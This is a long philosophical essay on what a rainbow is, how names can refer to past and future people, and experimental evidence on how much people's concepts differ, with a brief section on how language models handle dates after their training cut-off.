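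Science teachers often say that each observer sees a different rainbow. Arizona State University tells students that two friends looking at a rainbow see different ones, and that anyone who steps to the left or right sees a new one. Penn State's *rainbow bridge* quotes the optics writers Lee and Fraser, who say that no two people see exactly the same rainbow because each sees it around the shadow of their own head. This makes most sense if a rainbow is an *appearance*, the coloured arc as seen from a particular place. It then has a direction but no location, and it stops existing when the observer looks away. If new drops make a new rainbow, Nora is looking at a different one ten minutes later, because most of the original drops will have hit the ground.

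If we count rainbows by their drops, Nora sees two at once, because her eyes are about two and a half inches apart and receive light from different drops. Iida objects that two people looking at a desk also receive different light, from different parts of its surface, and nobody concludes that they see different desks. This shows that different light isn't enough to make different rainbows, but not that Nora and Tom see the same one, because two people can touch the same corner of a desk and a rainbow has no place they could both touch.

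The appearance account also has trouble with rainbows that nobody sees. A pain can't exist unless somebody feels it, but Nora and Tom don't expect the rainbow to vanish just because they go indoors. Iida's sufficient condition for an unseen rainbow to exist is that somebody with normal vision, looking at the sky from a suitable place at that time, would see a multicoloured arch. An opponent could reply that there were no colours, and so no rainbows, before there were eyes. Iida thinks this confuses what we describe with what we use to describe it. We use sentences to describe dinosaurs, although there were no sentences when they lived, and we can likewise use the colours we see to describe ancient rainbows.

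### A physical event

Iida's own view is that a rainbow is a physical event made up of an enormous number of smaller events, in which raindrops bend and reflect sunlight. It takes place wherever those drops and rays are, whether or not anyone observes it. Nora and Tom see different parts of the same event, like two spectators watching a baseball game from opposite ends of the field. Ten minutes later the same event may still be going on with new drops, just as a game continues after a substitution.

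On this account, the arch is only how the event looks to creatures like us. Iida imagines a creature that perceives different wavelengths of light as different pitches, and says it would hear rainbows. He compares his view with Leibniz's distinction between nominal and real definitions. A nominal definition of a rainbow, such as "a coloured bow in the sky", gives the features by which people recognise one. A real definition explains what a rainbow is and how it comes about. This distinction resembles Putnam's separation of a word's stereotype from whatever determines its extension.

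Like Putnam, Iida tests the idea with an invented discovery. Suppose scientists found that some of the arcs people see after rain come from a previously unknown interaction between light and particles in the drops, and that only a well-equipped scientist could tell these arcs from the others. He thinks we would probably say there were two kinds of rainbow, and eventually give each its own name. But if engineers produced arcs at will on dry days, he expects we would call them artificial rainbows, not real ones. He takes the eventual separate names as evidence that the physical cause matters more than the look. But until then, people would call both kinds "rainbow", which suggests the look matters too.

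The event has a less natural shape than a baseball game. Every sunlit drop in the shower sends light out at 42°, including drops whose light reaches nobody, so the event extends beyond any arc anyone sees. Iida accepts that someone who walks round to the far side of a fountain, where no arc is visible, still sees the event that is the rainbow. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that a person who sees no arch doesn't see a rainbow. He also concedes that without our kind of vision there would be no point in treating these small events as one. The event exists independently of us, but how people see determines which physical events they group under the word.

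### Public hallucinations

Van Fraassen denies that a rainbow is an object or an event. When somebody says they see the rainbow too, he asks, "See what too?" If a rainbow were a thing, simultaneous observations and photographs would all locate it in the same place, and they don't. But a rainbow isn't private like a dream or an after-image, because cameras capture it, and the angle between sun, cloud and viewer is always 42°. He calls rainbows, mirages and reflections *public hallucinations*. According to a blog post by the philosopher Feser (2026), van Fraassen distinguishes those that are images of something real, such as a tree reflected in water, from those that are not, such as rainbows.

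On this view a rainbow is not an object, so it has no location, and Nora and Tom don't see the same one. No object is there when nobody is looking either, although a camera left running would still record an arc. Ten minutes later, the same relation between sun, rain and viewer may still hold, but no object has lasted those ten minutes.

Van Fraassen says that rainbows "are not objects, events or processes". Rainbows have no common location for all observers, which is a good reason to deny that they are objects. It is a weaker reason to deny that they are events, because people in different places often see different parts of a spread-out event. If the event account can explain the photographs and the constant angle, we don't need a further category for rainbows.

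Van Fraassen could still resist because he counts light as unobservable. He brings up rainbows while defending his view that we can accept a scientific theory without believing in the unobservable things it postulates. He describes a demonstration in which light shines into a box and a person looking in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam. If light is unobservable, he can hardly agree that anyone who sees a rainbow has observed an event made of light bending in drops.

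### A rainbow that lasted six hours

In *Are rainbows real?*, the philosopher Smith (2008) notes that the Guinness Book of Records listed a rainbow as continuously visible over Sheffield for about six hours on 14 March 1994. He doubts that anyone checked whether somebody was looking at it every second from 9am to 3pm. Presumably it was enough that a person in the right place would have seen it at any moment. On the appearance account, the record would require someone to have watched the whole time without moving, and even then the raindrops kept changing.

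The sun moved more than a quarter of the way round the horizon during those hours, and the bow must have moved with it. Smith suggests that it was one rainbow because people would have seen it without a break if they had been looking. Similarly, he suggests that Nora and Tom, standing in different places, are looking at the same rainbow if Nora could walk over to Tom and see an arc all the way. This fits how people talk, but it is strict. By this standard, if a small cloud had covered the sun for ten seconds at noon, there would have been two rainbows of about three hours each, though most people would probably say that the rainbow had come back.

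Even the location of this rainbow is unclear. Zhan and Murphy, in *Record confirmed for stunning Taipei rainbow that lasted for almost 9 hours*, place it over Wetherby, nearly forty miles north of Sheffield. On the event account, one rainbow could have covered both towns if the sunlit rain stretched that far.

The current record avoids some of these problems. Guinness World Records' *Longest lasting rainbow observation* credits Chinese Culture University in Taipei with 8 hours and 58 minutes on 30 November 2017. According to the Taipei Times (2018), the university collected 3,520 time-coded photographs, an average of one every nine seconds. Nobody at ground level could see a rainbow for the whole period, so students watched from several places on the mountainside. At one point they reported four rainbows. Guinness World Records reports only that at least one rainbow was visible throughout,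 while the Taipei Times describes a single rainbow that lasted nearly nine hours, and the photographs fit both descriptions equally well.

### Whether the dispute is about the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to test disagreements like this. He begins with William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

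His test is to ban the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. The new disagreement must be part of the original one, which roughly means that settling it either way would also settle the original. If they can't find such a sentence, the dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose Nora says she and Tom see the same rainbow, and Tom says they don't. If they describe the situation without using the word "rainbow", they agree that their light comes from different drops, that a person walking between them would see an arc all the way, and that a camera would record one if they both left. They could use "rainbow₁" for the arc as seen from one place and "rainbow₂" for the whole optical event. They would then agree that there are two rainbows₁ and one rainbow₂, so their dispute is verbal.

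A child who thinks the rainbow is a solid arch disagrees with Nora and Tom about more than a word. The child can say, without using "rainbow", that they will be able to touch the coloured thing if they walk far enough, and both of them will deny it.

The dispute between van Fraassen and defenders of the event account is harder to classify. They agree about what the photographs show. They may disagree about whether we should believe in light, but settling that wouldn't necessarily persuade van Fraassen that rainbows are events, so it is at best a related dispute. They might also disagree about whether all those bendings and reflections add up to one further event. Chalmers would have them stop using "event" too and try to restate their disagreement. He allows an exception for words that express very basic concepts, where a real disagreement can remain even if no other words can express it.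 A metaphysician could claim that "exists" is such a word. If it isn't, this part of the dispute looks verbal as well.

A dispute can be verbal even when both speakers mean the same thing by their words. Chalmers imagines that both sides in the squirrel case defer to their community, which uses "go round" in only one way. They then mean the same thing by it and one of them is wrong, but the dispute is still about a word. A verbal dispute can also be important. If a prize depends on one rainbow lasting six hours, the judges have to decide what counts as one rainbow.

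### What experts can settle

Deferring to physicists settles many questions about rainbows. If Tom believes he could reach the end of the rainbow by driving faster, he should give up that belief when a physicist explains the cone. Nora should likewise accept that the drops near the church don't produce Tom's bow.

Physicists and science writers disagree about what sort of thing a rainbow is. Simanek calls it an image, and Atmospheric Optics calls it a collection of rays that has no particular location. These experts could agree about every drop and angle and still count rainbows differently, so Nora and Tom would have to choose which expert to follow. Putnam's method of pointing at a sample doesn't help much either. When Nora points and says "that is a rainbow", she could be pointing at the arc as she sees it or at the whole event, and we can't tell which from the rule that something is a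 rainbow if it is the same sort of thing as *that*.

Everyday usage doesn't consistently favour one account. People who call a friend to the window and say "it's still there" are treating the rainbow as something public that lasts, which suits the event account best. People who say a rainbow followed their car home are talking about an appearance. Speakers can also combine the two in one sentence, such as "The rainbow that followed us home was visible from three villages", as they do with "London" in Chomsky's example.

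They still understand each other, partly because of the optics. The bow is in almost the same direction for everyone nearby, so if Nora shouts "Look, a rainbow!" and points, Tom can look along a line parallel to her arm and see an arc. He doesn't need to know whether she means an event or an appearance, because he would look the same way in either case. Smith thinks people can talk about rainbows however they like as long as it doesn't mislead them. He might tell a small child that there isn't really a coloured arch in the sky. If the child then started to think of rainbows as private illusions, he might say that the rainbow is really there, because he can see it too. Each answer corrects a different mistake. But if the child asks how many rainbows the two of them can see, he will have to choose a way of counting.

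## Past and future objects

Nora and Tom could look at the rainbow while they argued about it, but nobody can look at Socrates, who died in 399 BC, or at the first person on Mars, supposing that person won't be born for another fifty years. "Socrates was wise" and "The first person on Mars will be famous" each seem to be about someone. But Socrates no longer exists and the astronaut doesn't exist yet, so it isn't obvious who these sentences are about.

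### Three views of what exists

Philosophers disagree about whether past and future things exist. In *Common-Sense Temporal Ontology*, Graziani, Orilia and colleagues distinguish three main positions. *Presentists* hold that only present things exist. *Pastists* hold that past things exist too, but future things don't. *Eternalists* hold that past, present and future things all exist. Pastism is also called the growing block theory, because on this view the world grows as new moments come into existence.

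A presentist thinks "Dinosaurs exist" is false, although "Dinosaurs existed" is true. Pastists and eternalists can say that dinosaurs do exist, many millions of years before us. They can say this sounds wrong because someone who says that dinosaurs don't exist usually means that there are none now, just as someone who looks in the fridge and says there is no milk means there is none in the house. If "exist" means "exist now", all three parties agree that dinosaurs don't exist.

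"Socrates is admired" causes more trouble. If Nora admires Socrates today, a relation seems to hold now between them. Pastists and eternalists believe that both people exist, but presentists believe that only Nora does. A presentist might say that the sentence is really about Nora's state of mind. But people also admire Sherlock Holmes, so the presentist still has to explain how Socrates differs from him. The natural answer is that Socrates once existed, but opponents will ask what makes this true now if nothing of him is left. Pastists have the same problem with future people, such as when Tom says he envies the first person on Mars.

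Some philosophers take a position in between. Graziani and colleagues mention a version of pastism on which past things exist but lack consciousness, so Socrates exists but isn't thinking about anything.

### Naming what isn't here

Kripke's account of names works well for Socrates, because people named him while he was alive and his death didn't break the chain of speakers. A presentist can accept this history, but still has to explain how a word can now refer to a man who doesn't exist.

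A remark of Kripke's may help a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* quotes him as saying that in "suppose Hitler had never been born", the name "Hitler" still refers to something that would not exist in the situation described. So speakers can use a name to describe a situation in which the thing named doesn't exist. But Hitler did exist, so people had the chance to name him.

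Nobody can point at the first person on Mars, and nothing she does can affect how people talk now. Even if eternalism is right and she exists at her own time, she can't have started a causal chain that reaches us, because causes come before their effects.

People can name things they have never encountered by describing them. The chapter *descriptively introduced names* gives two examples. The astronomer Leverrier could not explain some irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he stipulated that "Neptune" would refer to the planet causing them. The philosopher Gareth Evans stipulated that "Julius" would refer to whoever invented the zip. Both had already affected the people who named them, Neptune by pulling on Uranus and Julius by inventing the zip, whereas a future person hasn't affected anybody.

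### Newman 1

Philosophers often discuss this problem using the name "Newman 1", which refers by stipulation to the first child born in the twenty-first century. David Kaplan considers the same child in *Dthat*, a 1970 talk published in 1978, but his sentence uses the invented word "dthat" instead of the name. "Dthat" turns a description into a kind of verbal pointing.

Suppose that John is the only spy. If he is suspicious, "The spy is suspicious" and "Dthat [the spy] is suspicious" are both true. In an imagined situation where Mary is the only spy, the first sentence would be true if she were suspicious, but the truth of the second would still depend on whether John was. The second expresses what Kaplan calls a *singular proposition*, a claim about a particular individual, whereas the first expresses a general claim about whoever fits the description.

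Kaplan then says that dthat first child of the twenty-first century will be bald. If that child's mother had gone into labour a day later, another child would have been born first, but Kaplan's claim would still have been about the child who was actually born first.

Kaplan had previously ruled this out. In *Quantifying In* (1968), he held that a name represents a thing to a thinker only if the name denotes the thing, the thing played a causal role in how the thinker acquired the name, and the name brings the thing to mind vividly enough. A future child can't meet the causal condition. In *Dthat*, Kaplan says he was mistaken to require that a thinker be *en rapport* with the subject of a singular proposition in this way. But he doesn't know what to do with the requirement, and wonders whether there are two kinds of singular proposition or only two ways of knowing them. He also grants that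 our grasp of such propositions is only "a bit of knowledge by description".

In *Time and Thisness*, Adams (1986) is inclined to think that there are not yet any singular propositions about future people, although there are some about people who have existed. If so, nobody in 1970 could have made a claim about that very child. Kaplan could only have claimed that whoever was born first would be bald.

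Another objection is that names like this make knowledge too easy to get. *Semantic Stipulation and Knowledge De Re* defines a type of name that a speaker introduces with a description but that has no descriptive content. When a speaker applies the description to the name, the sentence expresses a singular proposition. So in 1970 someone could have introduced "Newman 1" and immediately known, about one particular child, that this child would be the first of the century if there was one. It seems odd that anyone could learn a fact about a stranger just by making up a name. A defender of Kaplan could reply that this knowledge is very thin, or that the speaker can use the sentence correctly without fully grasping what it expresses.

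Externalists who accept Kaplan's example need to explain how a thought in 1970 could be about a child with whom nobody had had any contact. Putnam's Oscar might seem to support Kaplan, since he could talk about H₂O without being able to identify it, but Oscar had been drinking water all his life.

The child has since been born, presumably on 1 January 2001, so she is now twenty-five. If she read *Dthat*, she could reasonably say that Kaplan predicted she would be bald and that he has been wrong so far, but she probably wouldn't say that he had her in mind in 1970. These reactions are compatible if a sentence can be about someone without the speaker thinking about that person the way we think about people we have met or heard of.

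It would be difficult to work out who she is, even with complete birth records. Many people celebrated the new century on 1 January 2000, and by their count the child is a year older. Time zones cause a further problem. When a baby was born just after midnight in eastern Kiribati, it was still the morning of 31 December in London, so she was among the first of the century by local time but belonged to the old one by Greenwich time. The description picks out a particular child only once people have agreed how to count centuries and hours, which is part of their modelling practice.

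### What people say exists

Most philosophers in this debate assume that presentism is common sense. Graziani and colleagues tested this assumption with an online questionnaire in 2022 and published the results in *Synthese* in 2023. They recruited 180 adults living in Italy, none of whom had a philosophy degree or was studying for one.

The researchers asked about the past and the future separately. Participants could say that past things exist and are located at past moments, that they don't exist but did, or that they never existed because the world has only just begun. The options for the future mirrored these, and the last was that future things never will exist because the world is about to stop. They included the two strangest options partly to catch people who weren't answering seriously. They also asked about Julius Caesar and "the first child born in 2024 in Italy", who, like Newman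 1, had not yet been born, but would be born sooner.

The researchers excluded 47 people who gave inconsistent answers, found the options unclear or chose one of the strange ones. Of the remaining 133, 85 gave presentist answers (63.9%), 25 pastist answers (18.8%) and 23 eternalist answers (17.3%). They had expected at least 90% to be presentists. The participants were not very sure of their views, and on average the presentists thought that only 52% of people would agree with them.

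Earlier experiments gave a very different result. Norton's *Experimental Philosophy on Time* reviews two that he ran with Latham and Miller. In each, about 600 participants read descriptions of six universes and chose the one most like ours. Roughly 70% chose a universe in which time passes, meaning that an objectively present moment exists and keeps changing. But few of them chose the presentist universe, and about half of all participants chose one in which past, present and future all exist.

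| | Presentism | Growing block | Eternalism, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian questionnaire | 63.9% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Six universes, first experiment | 17.4% | 34.3% | about 48% |
| Six universes, second experiment | 24.6% | 24.3% | about 51% |

Graziani and colleagues think the six descriptions were too long and difficult, with unfamiliar examples such as particles hitting a detector. A later experiment gives some support to this worry, although it used different descriptions. In *Our Naïve Representation of Time and of the Open Future*, Hodroj, Latham and Miller (2023) recruited 856 people online and had to exclude all but 124. Of those excluded, 579 had failed the comprehension questions, though some of them may have been careless rather than confused.

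Graziani and colleagues also found that people often answer a different question from the one the researchers have in mind. Many who say that the past exists mean that it has left traces, that people remember it or that nobody can change it. In the pretests for the Italian questionnaire, nine of the ten people first gave pastist or eternalist answers. After talking to the researchers, eight of those nine decided that presentism described their view better. The conversations may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or researchers who expected people to be presentists may have talked them into it.

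The order of the Italian questions may also have mattered. When the section on the future came first, 74.6% of participants gave presentist answers, compared with 51.6% when the past came first. The researchers noticed this gap only afterwards. Its uncorrected *p*-value was about 0.02, but it was not statistically significant once they corrected for making many comparisons. The figure of 64% is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

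### Different concepts or different beliefs

Suppose Nora chooses "Julius Caesar exists and is positioned in moments of the past" and Tom chooses "Julius Caesar does not exist, but he did when he was present". We can apply Chalmers's test by asking them to continue without the word "exist". They agree that Caesar lived in Rome, that he is dead, that nobody can meet him and that nothing can change what he did. If they have nothing left to argue about, Nora was using "exists" to mean "exists at some time" and Tom was using it to mean "exists now". The pretest conversations suggest that quite a few disagreements are like this.

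They might still disagree about whether a complete list of everything there is would include Caesar. Nora could say that the list is always the same, and Tom could say that it changes over time. This looks like a disagreement about time and not just about a word, although "everything there is" is suspiciously close in meaning to "everything that exists". This concept may be one of the very basic ones for which Chalmers allows an exception to his test.

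Graziani and colleagues tried to get participants to consider this deeper question. They told participants that "existence" meant concrete existence in physical space, not existence in memory, and asked them to think of their own flesh-and-blood selves at noon on 1 January 2020. If participants followed these instructions, the split among them is mostly a difference in beliefs, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether they did.

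Norton describes a better way to separate concepts from beliefs. He, Latham and Miller described two universes to participants, one in which time passes and one in which it doesn't. In the universe without passage, events are still earlier or later than one another, but "present" works like "here" and only indicates where the speaker is in time. Participants were asked which universe was more like ours, and then whether there was time in each. When the universe with passage was a growing block, large majorities said there was time in both universes, whichever one they thought was more like ours. People who disagreed about what our universe is like mostly agreed about what counts as time, which is good evidence that they share a concept.

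The result was less clear when the universe with passage was a presentist one. Of the people who thought that universe was like ours, only about 60% said there was time in the universe without passage, which was not significantly different from an even split. For some of them, passage may be part of what "time" means.

The same method could work for the concept of existence. An experimenter could ask Tom to suppose that eternalists are right about our universe, and then ask whether Caesar exists in it. If he says yes, he probably shares Nora's concept of existence and disagrees with her only about what the world is like. If he says no because Caesar is dead, he is probably using "exists" differently.

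### When the training text ends

Kaplan points out that many sentences have no fixed truth value, because what they express depends on when someone says them. He calls these *fugitive* sentences. "The first child born in Italy in 2024 does not exist yet" was true when the Italian participants filled in their questionnaires, at least by presentist standards. Its meaning hasn't changed, but anyone who says it now is wrong, because the child has since been born.

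A language model learns from text written at different times before a cut-off date, including many sentences that are true only at certain times. People use the model after that date, when things the text describes as current or planned may be over. The date itself can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models seem to have more than one partial cut-off, possibly from different stages of training, and that a model may state a cut-off that is too early while making up events from long after its training ended.

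van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for the year that a model treats as the present. One of their methods was simply to ask. The other used verb tense. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there" and measured whether it assigned more probability to "was" and "were" or to "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the past tense was no longer the more probable choice counted as the model's present.

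In 13 models that had completed only the first stage of training, that year was on average about ten months from the end of the training text. When one model's training switched to a second collection of documents, the year moved from 2022 to 2024, and counts of how often years appeared with each tense in those documents showed a similar shift. Answers to a direct question became reliable only after developers trained the models on sample instructions and responses. Both methods then gave a year close to the cut-off.

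The two methods no longer agreed when the researchers told a model that it was a different year. They gave a small model, trained to use a date in its instructions, every year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told it was 1988, it gave 1988 as the current year but still preferred the past tense for every year up to 2021. When told it was 2058, it gave 2058 but switched tense at 2030. Larger models sometimes did better. The best one stated the right year every time and matched it in tense for 53.3% of the years. The largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so stronger models may behave differently.

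Van Adrichem and colleagues also changed the models themselves. Retraining on text with shifted dates changed the year the models gave as the current one almost perfectly, but the tenses matched the target exactly in only one of eight cases. Directly editing the numbers that link years with tenses moved the year at which the models switched tense to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the models still gave the current year as about 2022 or 2023. The researchers found a consistent internal mechanism for choosing the tense, located at the words for the year, but none for stating the current year.

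We would expect a person who woke from a ten-year coma and learned the date to start talking about the missing years in the past tense, though they might sometimes slip, as people do when they write last year's date in January. These models could state the new date without making that adjustment, so a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that a model draws the usual conclusions from the date. In the terms used earlier, the model's answer can have the right content while "the current year" plays a different role in its inferences.

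Sometimes researchers want a model to treat events it has read about as still in the future, for example to test its forecasts fairly. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes instructions for a critic that checks a model's answers against a chosen date. An answer may mention that people had planned or announced a later event, if someone could have known this at the time, but not that the event has happened. With the date set to 2022, an answer could mention that people expected babies to be born in Italy in 2024, but not which one was born first.

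## Experiments on how far people differ in what they mean

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how many ways people understand each of twenty familiar words and names, and how likely two people are to understand one in the same way. A poll can't measure either of these, though it can show, for example, what share of people call a hot dog a sandwich.

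### Is a seal more like a whale or a penguin?

The experiment's participants were 1,799 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace. Half answered questions about ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and half about ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each person had one target, such as the seal, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians twice. For each pair, they chose which of the two was more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. About 90 people judged each target.

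Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Someone choosing at random would do so in 50%, so most people were not guessing. But they answered both times in one session, so some may have remembered their first choice.

Agreement between people is harder to interpret. Marti and colleagues report that it averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these can't be ordinary rates of agreement. If a share *p* of people choose the whale, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 50% when people split evenly and higher for any other split, so no word could average 33%. An average of 50% would also require a near tie on almost every question, but their graph includes some answers that hardly anyone gave and others that nearly everyone gave.

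Marti and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they calculated the figure. They may have corrected for chance, so that 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect agreement. A score of 50% would then mean that two people agree on 75% of the questions.

People split almost evenly on some individual questions. Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues report in *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?* that 44% of people thought a seal was more similar to a whale than to a penguin, so two people picked at random would agree about 51% of the time.

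### How the researchers counted variants

To count the variants of a word, Marti and colleagues sorted people into clusters whose members gave similar answers. They used a Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model that doesn't need the number of clusters to be fixed in advance. It adds people to clusters one at a time, like customers choosing tables. Suppose the model has already placed *i* people. Before the answers are taken into account, the next person has a probability of *x*/(*i* + 1) of joining a cluster of *x* people, and 1/(*i* + 1) of starting a new one. The model then combines these probabilities with a measure of how well each grouping explains the answers.

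The researchers set the model's noise so that two members of a cluster would give the same answer to 88% of questions, the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. People therefore fall into different clusters only if their answers differ clearly more than one person's do from one occasion to the next. With these settings, a model sorting only two people would favour putting them together if they agreed on at least 26 of the 36 choices.

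The starting probabilities favor multiple clusters. For 100 people, the expected number is about 5.2, and the probability of a single shared cluster is only 1%. But Marti and colleagues got similar results when they gave every possible grouping the same starting probability, which raises the expected number to more than 25. The answers must therefore have influenced the results much more than the starting probabilities did.

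A sample of 90 people will miss rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. If an ecologist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen yet. If nearly every species has turned up several times, few are probably missing. The main part of the estimate is

> *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

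where *S* is the number of clusters in the sample, *n* the number of people, *f*₁ the number of clusters with one person and *f*₂ the number with two. The researchers used a version with a further correction, which is zero when no cluster has exactly three people.

Suppose the model finds 8 clusters among 100 people. Three clusters contain one person each, two contain two people each, and the other three contain 60, 20 and 13 people. The estimated number of clusters in the whole population is 8 + 0.99 × 9/4, or about 10.2.

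This figure depends heavily on the most unusual people in the sample. The estimate would have been about 20.4 if five of the eight clusters had held one person each, one had held two people, and two large clusters had held the other 93. A careless participant could easily end up alone in a cluster, and Marti and colleagues didn't exclude anyone from the analysis.

### What the numbers count

In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians. The researchers chose 105 adjectives for each set and recruited 1,000 new participants, who each judged two animals or two politicians by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed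 that Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the sample, from similarity choices | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Clusters in the sample, from adjectives | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two people share a cluster, from similarity choices | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

For the whole population, the species method gave 6 to 50 variants in the first experiment and 6 to 66 in the second, depending on the word. The abstract's claim of "at least ten to thirty" variants for common nouns is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, since the model gave as few as five for some animals.

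Marti and colleagues also compared the number of clusters for each word across the two experiments and found a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means that two lists are exactly proportional. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because two lists of positive numbers usually score fairly high. Two unrelated lists that each averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 4, would score about 0.86.

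The chance that two people share a cluster is probably more useful than the number of clusters. In the invented example with 8 clusters, two people picked at random would share one about 41% of the time, because 60 of the 100 people are in the same cluster. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet will not share our concept. This is true for all the politicians, but not for the animal with the highest chance of a shared cluster, 70%.

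The clustering model also finds fewer clusters when the test has fewer questions. It has to divide people into separate groups even if their views of finches vary continuously, as height does. "Nine variants" of a word therefore means nine patterns of answers that this test could tell apart, and a longer test might well reveal more.

### How many people would agree with me?

Participants were poor judges of how common their own answers were. They guessed on average that about two thirds of people would agree with them, whether almost nobody gave the same answer or as many as 80% did. Their guesses rose only for the most popular answers. Lupyan and colleagues report that those who thought a seal was more like a whale expected 75% of people to say the same, but only 44% did.

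Two thirds is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about other people's answers. Suppose Nora starts out thinking that every split between the whale and the penguin is equally likely, and her only evidence is that she herself chose the whale. By the rules of probability, she should then expect two thirds of people to choose it. But she would be wrong to give nearly the same figure for every question, since some questions are much more divisive than others. Participants had some sense of which ones were. The rank correlation between their guesses and the actual agreement was 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they put the questions in exactly the right order.

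People who expect others to mean the same thing by a word have little reason to ask. Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, in which the parties stop using the disputed word, can help Nora and Tom only if one of them suspects that they mean different things by it.

Yet people mostly seem to understand each other, and Lupyan and colleagues consider three explanations. The differences may rarely matter outside special contexts, people may quickly repair or work around them, or serious misunderstandings may be more common than we think. The second is close to Davidson's view that hearers adjust to each speaker as they go along. The experiments on similarity can't show which explanation is right because they didn't involve conversation.

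### Different conceptions or different contents

Suppose Nora says a seal is more like a whale because both are mammals, and Tom says it is more like a penguin because both come ashore. They would still point to the same animals at the zoo, and they may not have different beliefs about seals. The question doesn't specify which trait to compare, so each of them had to choose one. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity judgements depend on such choices, but argue that different answers still indicate some underlying difference between people.

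The model found at least nine clusters for every politician, but on Kripke's account a name like "Abraham Lincoln" refers to one man, whatever people believe about him. The clusters are therefore groups of people with similar conceptions, and people in different clusters may still share the content of a word. Matching responses on tasks like these don't guarantee identical concepts either, according to *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate.

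We can learn more about what people mean by a word by testing which things they apply it to. In 1973 the linguist William Labov varied the height and width of vessels and asked people whether each was a cup or a bowl. They agreed about the extreme shapes but disagreed about those in between.

Three of the same researchers had earlier run a similar study of twenty words. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) asked 104 people to choose between a word and its opposite for 200 short descriptions. For example, participants decided whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, whether dusk is day or night, and whether the top surface in an upside-down house is the ceiling or the floor. The researchers excluded 11 people for unreliable or repetitive answers. The rest gave the same answer to a slightly reworded question 86% of the time. The model estimated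 about five variants of each word's meaning.

These answers reveal more about what people mean by a word, but some of the questions could divide people who mean the same thing by it. Participants had to decide, for example, whether spanking a child to keep them from becoming spoiled is love or hate, and whether executing a guilty man is justice or injustice. People who agree about what "justice" means can still disagree about the death penalty.

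The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases to get a rough estimate of the *maximum* variation for each word. They later describe their results as lower bounds, because the model favours fewer clusters and a larger sample might contain more. Both descriptions can be right if "maximum" refers to the kind of question and "lower bound" to the number of people. The study doesn't show how often people disagree about typical cases.

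It is also odd that the model found about five variants for every word, from "sun" to "justice". Fewer than fifty people judged each word, and with so few people, the usual starting probabilities predict between four and five clusters before any answers are counted. When the researchers gave every grouping the same starting probability, the estimate rose to only seven, so the answers did limit the number. But it would be risky to conclude that "sun" and "justice" have equally many variants.

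An externalist would also want to know whether people defer to correction. Someone who calls a 17-year-old an adult might take it back after learning the legal age, as Alf took back his claim about arthritis. Neither experiment gave people a chance to change their minds after a correction.

### Borderline cases

People might also disagree about dusk because it is a borderline case for all of them. If Nora and Tom both think dusk is neither quite day nor quite night, each has to pick one more or less arbitrarily, so different answers don't show that they have different concepts.

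Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two sources of disagreement in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the shape of the eyebrows and mouth. In the first experiment, 253 people passed faces along in chains, each using a slider to change one feature to make the face as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. In the second, 684 new participants rated 1,028 of these faces for six emotions, including happiness and sadness.

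When the researchers combined the six ratings into scores for positive and negative emotion, raters disagreed most about the ambiguous faces, as expected. The average distance between two people's scores was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, 0.72 for happy ones and 0.71 for sad ones. But ratings of how *happy* a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. If people disagreed only about borderline cases, these ratings should have varied more for the ambiguous faces.

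People agreed more about the emotions a face didn't show than about the one it did. For happy faces, the standard deviation was 0.59 for ratings of happiness and 0.46 for ratings of sadness. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people share clear limits on where a word applies, and that careless use of the sliders can't explain the remaining disagreement. The second conclusion is less secure, because someone who sees no sadness will put the slider at the end, which leaves less room for ratings to vary. The researchers also don't report asking anyone to rate the same face twice, so some of the variation could come from people being inconsistent with themselves. And two people who rate a face as fairly happy and extremely happy may both be willing to call it "happy".

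### Comparing definitions

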